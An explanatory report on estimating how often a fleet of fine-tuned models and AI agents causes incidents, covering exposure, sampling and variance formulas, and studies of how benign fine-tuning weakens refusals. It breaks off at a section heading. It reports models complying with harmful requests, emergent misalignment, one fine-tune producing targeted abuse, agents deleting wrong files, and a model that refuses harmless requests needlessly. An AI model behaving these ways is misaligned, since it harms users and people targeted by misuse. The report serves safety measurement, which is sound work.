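# Estimating Incident Rates Across a Large Fleet of Fine-Tuned Models and AI Agents

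## What a fleet-wide incident rate is and who needs one

A fleet-wide incident rate is an estimate of how often a population of AI systems causes a defined kind of harm, relative to how much people use them. The systems usually descend from one large base model, which thousands of customers and other people adapt to their own purposes, often without telling its developer. Some of these adapted systems will leak a customer's records or delete the wrong files more often than others. Nobody can test them all, so anyone who wants a rate for the population has to estimate it from partial evidence.

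Several kinds of organisation need a fleet-wide incident rate. A company that hosts customers' models needs to know whether a new safeguard is worth its cost. A developer about to publish a model's parameters wants to know what the last release led to, because it cannot recall the parameters afterwards. A regulator wants to know whether harm is growing, and an insurer has to set premiums. None of them can look the rate up. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks.

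### How one model becomes thousands of systems

People adapt a base model in two main ways. The first is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on additional data to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. The extra training changes the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output), so the result is strictly speaking a new model, and the developer's safety tests of the original no longer fully apply to it.

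A developer can build an agent without changing the model's parameters, by supplying instructions, tools and permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. Such actions include creating files and delegating work to other agents. Two agents built on the same base model pose very different risks if one has read access to a calendar and the other has the password to a payments system.

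The unit to count is therefore the deployment, not the model or the company that made it. A *deployment* here means one fine-tuned model or agent configuration in use by one operator, though in the glossary of Bengio's report it means the process of putting a system into use. Two hospitals that run the same fine-tuned model count as two deployments because their staff use it for different work. The *fleet* is all the deployments whose combined risk somebody wants to estimate.

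Fleets grow large because adapting a model costs much less than training one, and because people adapt models that others have already adapted. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied download records from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and found a layer of intermediaries between base-model developers and users. These intermediaries fine-tune models, repackage them, or quantize them, which means storing the parameters at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Even the size of one family is uncertain. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in August 2026, according to Constellation Research, while Alibaba gave a figure above 300,000 in a statement that Fortune (2026) reported.

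In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) advise developers who publish their models' parameters, or "weights", to consider a distribution of possible variants when assessing safety before release, because other people will modify the single system the developers tested.

### Who can see which data

The evidence about a fleet is spread across parties who mostly do not share it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts this evidence into three kinds: where companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. In the paper's account of the supply chain, no party holds all of it.

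A host is a company that runs models on its own servers and sells access to them. It has the best view of traffic, since it can count sessions exactly and, in principle, search them for incidents. But its customers expect confidentiality, and Stein and colleagues suggest that hosts may have to work with anonymised data. A host also sees only text, not its consequences, so a command to delete a folder looks the same in a server log whether or not it was the right folder. Tse and colleagues make a similar point about companies that sell access to closed models, which still see little of what customers do with those models.

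The publisher of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, sees almost nothing of its use after release. Download counts are still available, and Longpre and colleagues treat them as the closest available proxy for adoption, but one download may lead to a million sessions or none. Tse and colleagues add the behaviour of publicly hosted derivatives and patterns of abuse on comparable closed models as indirect signals. Many operators also run open-weight models on rented cloud servers, where a host processes the traffic. The data are fully dispersed only when operators use their own hardware.

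An operator knows its own deployment better than anyone else does, including the complaints and the cost of the clean-up, but it knows nothing about other operators' deployments.

Regulators and insurers depend on what others send them, and many incidents are never reported. The EU's AI Act relies largely on documents that providers submit before a product reaches the market, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that the periodic updates required afterwards may not let regulators monitor agents effectively. The Act also provides for reports of serious incidents, but these go to different authorities. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of those authorities has a mandate to pool or publish the reports. California's law on frontier models applies to only a handful of developers and covers only catastrophic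 harms, security breaches and losses of control. An insurer has its own policyholders' claims and whatever applicants disclose.

Shared vocabulary might help these parties combine what they have. But NIST, the US standards agency, found that the terms and methods for monitoring deployed AI systems are "still nascent and scattered across the field", so the definitions need some care.

### Incident, exposure, rate

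An *incident* is an event that meets a definition of harm or unauthorised behaviour written before counting begins. "The agent did something bad" is too vague, because two people reading the same log would count differently. For an agent with access to a company's files, a workable definition might be "deletes a file, or sends it outside the company, without the user's authorisation". Mengesha and colleagues offer a template that makes the choices explicit: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many of these events occur in this period?

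They call the opportunity part of the template *exposure*, or "the opportunity for harm to occur". Here the unit of exposure is the session, meaning one conversation with a model or one run of an agent on one task. This is a compromise, because an agent that works for six hours has more chances to go wrong than a chatbot that answers a single question. An analyst could count hours or actions instead, but sessions have the advantage that hosts and operators can usually count them.

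The *incident rate* is incidents divided by exposure, given per 100,000 sessions.

Dividing the number of incidents by exposure can reverse the conclusion that the count alone suggests. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The failures rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. These figures are rough because they extend OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT to the whole market. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated their uncertainty, they found only a 59% probability that exposure had risen and the failure rate had fallen. The example still shows how a count of incidents can hide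 a falling rate.

For a single deployment, the expected number of incidents is exposure times rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) has this formula with queries in place of sessions: the volume of queries times the probability that one of them fails. The *fleet total* adds up the same product over every deployment. If deployment $i$ has $E_i$ sessions in a month and a rate of $r_i$ incidents per session, the expected total for $N$ deployments is

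$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{N} E_i \, r_i$$

and the fleet-wide rate is $T$ divided by all the sessions, $\sum E_i$. The formula is trivial, but nearly every term in it is unknown. For most fleets nobody has a complete list of the deployments, let alone their sessions or their rates.

### An invented fleet

The worked examples from here on use the following invented fleet. It has a few very busy deployments, a middle tier, and a long tail of small ones. The small deployments have higher incident rates, on the assumption that their operators test less.

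| Group | Deployments | Sessions per deployment per month | Sessions in the group | Mean rate per 100,000 | Expected incidents per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1,200,000 | 60 million | 2 | 1,200 |
| B | 500 | 60,000 | 30 million | 5 | 1,500 |
| C | 5,000 | 2,000 | 10 million | 20 | 2,000 |
| Fleet | 5,550 | | 100 million | 4.7 | 4,700 |

Group C handles 10% of the sessions and causes 43% of the incidents. Group A handles 60% of the sessions but causes about a quarter of the incidents. Someone who looked only at the busiest deployments would miss most of the incidents.

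The fleet-wide rate of 4.7 is a weighted average, in which each deployment counts in proportion to its sessions. A plain average over deployments gives something very different:

$$\frac{50 \times 2 + 500 \times 5 + 5{,}000 \times 20}{5{,}550} \approx 18.5$$

That is the expected rate of a deployment picked at random from a list where nine out of ten deployments belong to group C. It is useful to an inspector who wants to know what a typical operator's system is like. But multiplying it by 100 million sessions gives a forecast of about 18,500 incidents a month, almost four times too many. Readers can easily make this mistake without noticing, because a study that tests a random selection of models and averages the results has computed the plain average.

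Rates also differ within each group. In the invented fleet, the standard deviation of the rates, a measure of how far they typically lie from the mean, is twice the mean. Because a rate cannot fall below zero, a spread that wide implies that many deployments in a group have rates well below the mean and a few have rates far above it.

### Three questions with different answers

The expected total is 4,700 incidents a month, which may be all a host needs to decide how many people to hire for incident response. A regulator may care more about how many deployments exceed some limit, say 50 incidents per 100,000 sessions. The table doesn't give enough information to work out that number. Suppose that in each group one deployment in five has five times the group's mean rate and the other four never cause an incident. The standard deviation is then exactly twice the mean, as required, and 1,000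 deployments exceed the limit, all of them in group C. Now suppose the rates follow a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that statisticians often use for rates. With the same means and standard deviations, about 620 deployments exceed the limit. The expected total is 4,700 in both cases, so even a perfect estimate of it would not distinguish the two fleets.

An insurer also needs to know how bad a very bad month could be, which depends on whether deployments go wrong separately or together. If incidents occur independently and at a constant average rate, the number in a month is a *Poisson count*, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For a mean of 4,700, the standard deviation is about 69, so 95% of months would have between roughly 4,570 and 4,830 incidents, and a month with 6,000 would practically never happen. If an update to the base model doubled every rate in one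 month out of twenty, the long-run average would rise by only 5%, to 4,935, but an insurer that had priced the fleet on that average would be in trouble in the months with about 9,400 incidents.

### From counts to rates

Those calculations start from known rates, but in practice people have a count and want the rate behind it. An operator in group A who finds 24 incidents in a month's 1.2 million sessions has measured 2 per 100,000, but a true rate of 1.5 or 2.5 could easily have produced the same count. A *95% interval* expresses this uncertainty. The standard interval for a Poisson count of 24 is 15.4 to 35.7, or about 1.3 to 3.0 incidents per 100,000 sessions. The 95% means that if many operators computed intervals this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

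Small counts call for some outside knowledge, and Bayesian statistics has a way of putting it in. The analyst writes down a *prior*, the probabilities assigned to the possible rates before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to get a *posterior*. Take a group C deployment in the version of the fleet where one deployment in five is bad, with a rate of 100 per 100,000, and the rest never fail. The prior probability that this one is bad is 20%. A month of 2,000 sessions then passes without an incident. A bad deployment would cause two incidents a month on average, and a Poisson count with a mean of 2 is zero with probability $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%. By Bayes' theorem the posterior probability is

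$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.135}{0.2 \times 0.135 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 0.033$$

One month with no observed incidents cuts the probability from 20% to about 3%. Most of that reassurance depends on the prior, which itself needs a source.

### Why nobody tests everything

The alternative to estimating is to test each deployment. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 sessions on each one and passes the records to a *judge*, a model or person that decides whether a recorded session contains an incident. Testing 5,550 deployments this way would produce 55.5 million sessions to judge, more than half of the fleet's real traffic in a month. For a group C operator, 10,000 sessions is as much as five months of ordinary use.

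The results would still be poor, because a group A deployment with the average rate would cause 0.2 incidents in 10,000 sessions, and about 82% of such tests would find none. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, had the same problem with Qwen3-8B, a small model they had fine-tuned to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs per model typically produced no failures, and they note that "zero is not a rate". They needed a few hundred thousand runs to establish by direct counting that the fine-tuned model failed less often than the base model on a single programming task.

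An estimate for a whole fleet has to draw on four sources of evidence, none of which is sufficient alone. Tests on a sample of deployments measure the rate directly, but only for the deployments in the sample. A hierarchical model extends those results to untested deployments. In such a model, each deployment has its own rate, drawn from a distribution that the analyst also estimates. Incident reports come from real use anywhere in the fleet, but they exclude incidents that nobody noticed or reported. Where there are no data, analysts can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates and their uncertainty from people who know the field.

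## Finding out how much fine-tuned models differ

A developer that has tested its base model thoroughly knows little about the models that customers make from it. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful, and testing the base model again will not reveal the change. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for auditing fine-tuned models, notes that the change exists only in the fine-tuned copy, so whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure it.

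This would be a minor problem if fine-tuning shifted every model by the same amount, because an analyst could test a handful, measure the shift and apply it to the rest. The number of deployments to test therefore depends on how much they differ. Suppose an analyst picks $n$ deployments at random from a group, measures each one's incident rate perfectly and averages the results. The *standard error* of that average, its typical distance from the group's true mean, is roughly the standard deviation of the rates divided by $\sqrt{n}$. In the invented fleet, the standard deviation is twice the mean, so getting the standard error down to 20% of the mean takes $(2/0.2)^2 = 100$ deployments per group. If the standard deviation were half the mean, seven would be enough.

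Nearly all the evidence on how much fine-tuned models differ comes from safety benchmarks, which measure how models respond to fixed sets of test requests, not the models' incident rates.

### Runs, seeds and data

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much safety scores vary when nothing important seems to have changed. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, that had no safety-related questions and contained 14,624 examples each. Training ran for five epochs (passes through the data), and they saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each one. They did each run with five different random seeds, numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. This produced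 100 checkpoints, and a further experiment on Llama brought the total to 150.

The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, from hate speech to unqualified medical advice. A judge model decided whether each response fulfilled the request, and the harmfulness score is the share of responses that did. Fine-tuning on the original datasets raised the score substantially for both models.

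Some of the variation arises because a language model picks each word partly by chance, to a degree set by its "temperature". At a temperature of 0.7, five runs of the benchmark on the same checkpoint gave different scores, which generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for base models. When a user asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model responded with a reprimand in one run and with the abuse in another.

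The training seed matters too. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, on identical data and settings. Some of that gap comes from chance in the responses, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7. On 440 requests, that chance has a standard deviation of at most about 0.02, which would typically separate the highest and lowest of five models by 0.05. The seed probably explains much of the rest. But Fraser and colleagues picked this case as the most extreme of 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch, so the size of the gap is partly luck.

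To see how much the data matter, Fraser and colleagues had Llama write its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on those using the same procedure. The harmfulness scores were much lower than with the original answers. One epoch on the self-written Dolly answers even made the model safer than the base, and further training left it only slightly worse. The content of the data therefore seems to matter more than the act of training. This makes incident rates harder to estimate across a fleet, since every customer brings different data.

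Running the benchmark again on the same model averages out the chance in its responses, but it does nothing about differences between seeds and datasets. If $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between models and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation between runs on one model, testing $n$ models $m$ times each gives an average with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m}{n}}$$

Only a larger $n$ shrinks both terms.

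### Harmless data with mixed effects

The direction of the change is less certain than that paper's title suggests. A year later, members of the same Canadian research group ran a broader experiment, training four models on five harmless datasets (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*). They found that only Llama-3.2-1B became more harmful on average. Two models with 8 billion parameters were about as harmful as before, and Qwen3-4B became safer.

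The two experiments used different measures. Fraser and colleagues counted fulfilled requests, while the later work mainly used Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions replied to unsafe requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Some of the apparent difference between fine-tuned models therefore comes from Llama Guard's mistakes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that changing the benchmark or the judge could change the conclusion.

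Language alone can produce large differences. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight other languages and fine-tuned six small models on each of the nine versions. Repeating this with different seeds and settings produced 357 models. Gemma-3-4B barely changed in English tests after English training. After Portuguese training, it complied with four times as many unsafe requests in Portuguese as the original model had. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, complied with fewer unsafe requests after training in every language except Chinese, perhaps because the training had damaged the model generally. A host that tests only in English would miss the increase in Portuguese.

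Researchers partly understand why harmless data have this effect. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of Llama-3-8B and found that the fine-tuned model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more compliant in general. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) studied a hosted setting, where customers upload data and the provider does the training. It found that models complied with harmful requests more often after training on school mathematics, sentiment classification or code.

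The damage can grow unevenly during training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. Its safety score fell from about 5 to 4 while its parameters were changing fastest, then to below 1 as the changes slowed. If that pattern is common, two customers who train on the same data could end up with models that differ greatly in safety because one trained a little longer.

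### Specialist models

Customers mostly fine-tune models for a field of work. *SafeCOMM* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) trained three models on telecommunications questions and measured the share of harmful responses to DirectHarm, a general set of harmful prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share rose from 11.3% to 27.0% after training on a dataset of 600,000 examples, and to 17.5% after training on one of only 80. Even a small customer dataset can therefore make a model less safe.

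They also tested two publicly available telecom models. On HexPhi, another set of harmful prompts, 73% of the Llama-based model's responses and 88.5% of the Gemma-based model's were harmful, compared with 6.9% and 3.0% for the original models. The telecom models' developers had continued training the original models on a large body of telecom text, then trained them to follow instructions using data that included no explicit safety examples.

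The field a model is fine-tuned for predicts little about how its safety will change, as medical models show. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), one medical version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraMedical, went from 1.6 to 61.2 on a measure of unsafe responses, while another reached only 4.8. The result also depends on the test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their bases and found that UltraMedical was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

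Larger models also do not reliably stay safer after fine-tuning. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, scored Qwen3-8B at 5.60 and its medically fine-tuned version at 4.50, where higher is safer. The score fell further for the 32-billion-parameter version, from 6.40 to 4.85.

### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

These models differed in how willing they were to carry out harmful requests. *Emergent misalignment* is a different failure, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues for measuring it separately from the loss of refusals. The distinction matters for incident counts because an emergently misaligned model can cause harm even when the user has asked for nothing harmful.

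Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with between 8 and 671 billion parameters, judged more than a million responses, and found the effect consistently across seeds in only two models. Larger models were more susceptible, and stopping training earlier often avoided the problem. Both accounts can be true, since the effect may occur in every model family but appear consistently in only a few models. For estimating incident rates across a fleet, it is more useful to know how consistently the effect appears.

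If only 2% of a group's deployments had an effect of this kind, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them about two times in three. Affected models also misbehave more on some questions than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly. Models fine-tuned from the same base may therefore fail on the same questions. A later section discusses such shared faults.

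### Fine-tunes that people have published

Most of these researchers trained their own models, which lets them change one thing at a time but doesn't show how the models that customers and strangers train turn out. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited models that other people had published on Hugging Face. They mainly wanted to test a patch that restores safety, but they measured each model before applying the patch.

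The researchers started with the base models of 1 to 2 billion parameters that people had adapted most often. Four of these had a total of 2,688 adapted versions, and a keyword filter on the descriptions left 1,298. The researchers then used a language model to check whether each description documented the task, method, dataset and safety measures. They chose a varied set by hand from the well-documented models, deliberately including some whose makers had removed refusals or trained on harmful examples. The final 14 checkpoints descend from two families. Three are official releases, and the other 11 are models that someone else had adapted.

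The table shows how many points each model's scores differ from those of the official instruction-tuned model, on scales of 0 to 100. A negative number means the model did worse. The overall score also covers general ability and refusal of harmless requests.

| Model | Made for | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama-3.2-1B family* | | | | |
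| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, using content-safety data | −14.2 | −29.9 | −14.3 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software interfaces | −1.1 | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling functions | −5.7 | +4.3 | −3.8 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| code-instruct | Writing code | −3.1 | −2.1 | −1.2 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions step by step | +6.2 | +11.6 | +3.0 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +3.7 |
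| *Qwen3-1.7B family* | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −13.8 |
| DynaGuard | Screening for unsafe content | +0.5 | −4.3 | −10.1 |
| hh_harmful | Following instructions, using harmful data | −2.7 | +2.9 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using tools | +18.5 | +8.2 | −0.9 |

A model's purpose is a poor predictor of its scores. The two coding models lost 13.5 and 3.1 points on harmful requests. The worst result on that scale came from a model that its maker had trained on content-safety data, while the model with its refusals removed lost less than 2 points. Qwen3-1.7B-FC had the largest gain, but it also fell almost 30 points on the scale for needless refusals, so its users may find it unhelpful.

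Across the 11 models, the average change on harmful requests is a loss of 1.7 points, with a standard deviation of about 9. The average alone is misleading because the effect of fine-tuning varies so much between models. This variation also means that testing more models improves the estimate of the average far more than repeating the test on each one. Even if run-to-run noise had a standard deviation of 2 points, five runs per model instead of one would cut the standard error of the average by about 2%, while testing five times as many models would cut it by 55%.

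Han and Takahashi warn against treating their averages as population rates, because they selected well-documented models rather than sampling at random. Their judges were also noisy. Three judge models voted on each response from the patched models, and all three agreed on only 22% of the responses. Every model also ran under the same instructions to refuse unsafe requests, whereas real operators write their own instructions.

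*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) chose its base models, training methods and datasets by how often they appear on Hugging Face. These choices are therefore typical of what people publish, but computing costs ruled out a much larger study. Public listings also leave out the fine-tuned models that companies keep private.

### From a benchmark score to an incident rate

A benchmark score of 20% does not mean that 20% of sessions end in an incident, because almost nobody using a tax assistant asks it for a death threat. For incidents that begin with a harmful request, the rate per session is roughly

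$$r = q \times c \times h$$

where $q$ is the chance that a session contains such a request, $c$ the chance that the model complies, and $h$ the chance that compliance leads to an incident, given the system's tools and safeguards. A benchmark speaks only to $c$.

Ranking deployments by benchmark score can put them in the wrong order, because incident rates also depend on how often users make harmful requests. In the invented fleet, a deployment in group B could have that group's average rate of 5 incidents per 100,000 sessions if it received 100 harmful requests per 100,000 sessions, its model complied with 20% of them, and safeguards stopped three-quarters of the results. An internal tool for accountants could have the same safeguards and a model that complies with 80% of harmful requests. If only 10 of its sessions in 100,000 contain a harmful request, its rate is $10 \times 0.8 \times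 0.25 = 2$ per 100,000, which is lower than the first deployment's despite the worse benchmark score.

Even $c$ is hard to estimate from a benchmark. SORRY-Bench has the same number of requests in each category, but real users don't make harmful requests in such even proportions. A response that is counted as fulfilling a request can also be harmless. When one of the fine-tuned Llama models in Fraser and colleagues' experiment was asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner, it replied with a prediction about the economy, and the judge counted the request as fulfilled.

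The safeguards around a model can outweigh the effect of fine-tuning. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same datasets through OpenAI's service, its harmfulness score fell. They suspect OpenAI applies extra safety measures during training or use. OpenAI also flagged their account partway through the experiment, apparently because of the benchmark's questions on political campaigning. An open-weight model on an operator's own server has no such protection unless the operator adds it.

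Benchmark results can still offer a first guess at how widely incident rates vary. Among deployments with similar users, tools and safeguards, a model that complies twice as often on the benchmark should have about twice the incident rate. A hierarchical model can later refine this guess.

That reasoning fails for incidents that involve no harmful request, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder while tidying a shared drive. Some medical tests come closer to measuring this kind of failure. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) included tests of demographic bias and of how models handle contradictions, and Qwen3-8B did worse on every safety measure after medical fine-tuning. To find out how often an agent deletes the wrong folder, a tester has to give it ordinary work, with the tools and permissions it has in real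 use, and count the mistakes.

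## Listing the deployments and choosing which to test

An analyst who cannot test every deployment needs a list from which to choose a sample. Statisticians call this list a *sampling frame*. A deployment missing from the frame cannot be sampled, so the estimate covers only the deployments in the frame.

Hosting providers have the best sampling frames because their billing records list their customers. These records are imperfect, since one account may serve several products. Everyone else has to build a frame from public sources, which for open-weight models mostly means Hugging Face.

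### What the public lists contain

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, put the number of model repositories on Hugging Face at 2.9 million in July 2026, and Hugging Face's *Models* page has since passed 3.19 million. A list of these repositories goes out of date quickly. The total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, according to a summary of Hugging Face's summer report in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), so a list made at New Year would have lacked about 18% of the repositories by the end of July. Constellation Research reported roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day.

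Most of these repositories hardly matter to an incident count. According to the same summer report, 85.6% of the models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of the fine-tuned models. An analyst can therefore cover most of the public fine-tunes by studying a small number of families, but may be tempted to skip the long tail of small deployments.

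The number of repositories also differs from the number of deployments, because a single repository may supply a thousand deployments or none. Many repositories hold repackaged copies of the same model, and some hold models that are not assistants. For example, the most downloaded of the 1.86 million models analysed in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) was a detector of explicit images.

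Download counts are a poor guide to which deployments are busiest. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. Bots and automated software tests fetch the same model repeatedly, which inflates the figures, especially for small models. But a company that downloads a model once and serves all its customers from its own copy adds only one to the count. Lambert and Brand still found that downloads correlate strongly with the other usage data they could get. That seems right for broad trends, such as the shift from American to Chinese models, but less so for the shares of individual developers. In their data, Qwen had more than twice as many downloads in February 2026 as the next eight developers combined. Yet on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's models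 processed the most text among open models that January. OpenRouter is only one market, so its figures are incomplete too, but an analyst who estimated sessions from downloads could be badly wrong about whose models are used most.

Public lists leave out private deployments. Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, files and links to outside services, give some idea of how large the gap can be. OpenAI said people had made more than 3 million of them. In March 2024, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, found that the largest outside index listed 798,000. They suggest that private GPTs, which other users cannot search for, may explain the difference. Another index advertised 507,000 GPTs but had 323,000 in its categories. The missing GPTs are unlikely to resemble the listed ones, because people have more reason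 to keep a company's internal assistant private than a recipe helper, and the assistant probably has more access to confidential files.

### Finding out which base model a model came from

Estimating the incident rate for models derived from one base model requires knowing which repositories to include in the sampling frame. Hugging Face has a field for the parent model, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier mapping project in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent.

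Model descriptions can fill some of the gaps. *HuggingBench*, a dataset drawn from Hugging Face, includes a task of naming the base model of each of 2,055 derived models. The dataset omits the parent field but keeps the rest of each description, which often names the parent. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a standard method scored 0.549 on this task, where 1 means that the right parent always ranked first. Moving any models named in the description to the top of the ranking raised the score to 0.831. This doesn't help when a model has no description, and Laufer and colleagues found that about a third had none.

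The weights are harder to leave out, and they can be used to identify a fine-tuned model's parent. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters only slightly, so the result remains far closer to its parent than to any independently trained model. The modelDNA tool compares parameters at fixed positions with those at the same positions in known base models. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it needs 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes. In a test on 15 published models with eight candidate parents, it identified the right parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the candidates, and it made no false matches. The test was small, and the tool's designers set it to abstain in doubtful cases.

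*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) compares models of different sizes and designs. Ritch found several models on Hugging Face whose stated parents appeared to be wrong. He calculated that comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with one another would take about 17 hours, excluding download time, and cost about $30 in computing. Checking stated parents is therefore cheap compared with running the safety tests.

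Neither method can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs without copying its parameters. Ritch's method classed Llama-3.2-1B as unrelated to Llama-3.1-8B, although Meta had made the smaller model by cutting down the larger one and then training it at length on the larger one's outputs. A distilled model may acquire faults from the model it was trained on, so a family tree based on parameters can leave out models that share a fault. Both methods also need access to the parameters, so they can't be used on most private deployments.

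### Ways to draw the sample

In a *simple random sample*, every deployment on the list has the same chance of selection, so nobody's judgement can bias the choice. But the design works badly for a fleet with a few very large deployments. A simple random sample of 200 deployments from the invented fleet would contain, on average, 180 from group C, 18 from group B and fewer than two from group A. About one sample in six would include none of the very large deployments in group A.

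A *stratified sample* fixes this by dividing the list into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. The analyst can then take all of the largest deployments and a small fraction of the rest. The analyst can also group deployments by base model, industry or the tools an agent has, as long as the list records them. If the analyst suspects that a widely copied fine-tune is faulty, recovered lineage can be used to put its descendants in their own stratum.

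Another option is *size-proportional sampling*, which gives each deployment a chance of selection in proportion to its sessions. A sample of 200 would again include all of group A, because each of its deployments would have a chance above 100%. The remaining 150 places would be split into about 112 for group B and 38 for group C. This method works best when busy deployments cause most of the incidents. In the invented fleet, the smallest deployments cause the most incidents, so the method selects too few deployments from group C.

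After choosing deployments, the analyst chooses sessions within each one, either by drawing from recorded traffic or by running new tasks that resemble it. Statisticians call this *two-stage sampling*.

### From the sample to the fleet

To get from the sample to a fleet total, the analyst weights each tested deployment by the inverse of its chance of selection. A deployment with a 1 in 10 chance stands for itself and nine others. If deployment $i$ had probability $\pi_i$ of entering the sample $s$, handles $E_i$ sessions a month, and produced $x_i$ incidents in $m_i$ tested sessions, the estimate of the fleet total is

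$$\hat T = \sum_{i \in s} \frac{1}{\pi_i} \, E_i \, \frac{x_i}{m_i}$$

This is the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*. Its average over many repeated samples equals the true total under any of the designs above, provided that every deployment had some chance of selection and the analyst knows that chance. A poor measure of size, such as downloads, makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as the analyst divides by the selection probabilities actually used. The formula also requires $E_i$, the real number of sessions, which only the operator can supply for most public models.

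The estimate's variance is the square of its standard error. For a stratified sample in which the deployments within each group are equally busy, as in the invented fleet, it is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat T) = \sum_h M_h^2 \left[ \left(1 - \frac{n_h}{N_h}\right) \frac{\sigma_h^2}{n_h} + \frac{\bar r_h}{n_h m_h} \right]$$

Group $h$ has $N_h$ deployments and $M_h$ sessions a month. The analyst tests $n_h$ of its deployments on $m_h$ sessions each. The group's mean rate is $\bar r_h$, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of its deployments' rates. The first term in the brackets comes from differences between deployments, and it vanishes when the analyst tests all of them. The second term is counting noise, the Poisson variation in the number of incidents in the tested sessions, which remains even when the analyst tests every deployment.

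### A test of 200 deployments

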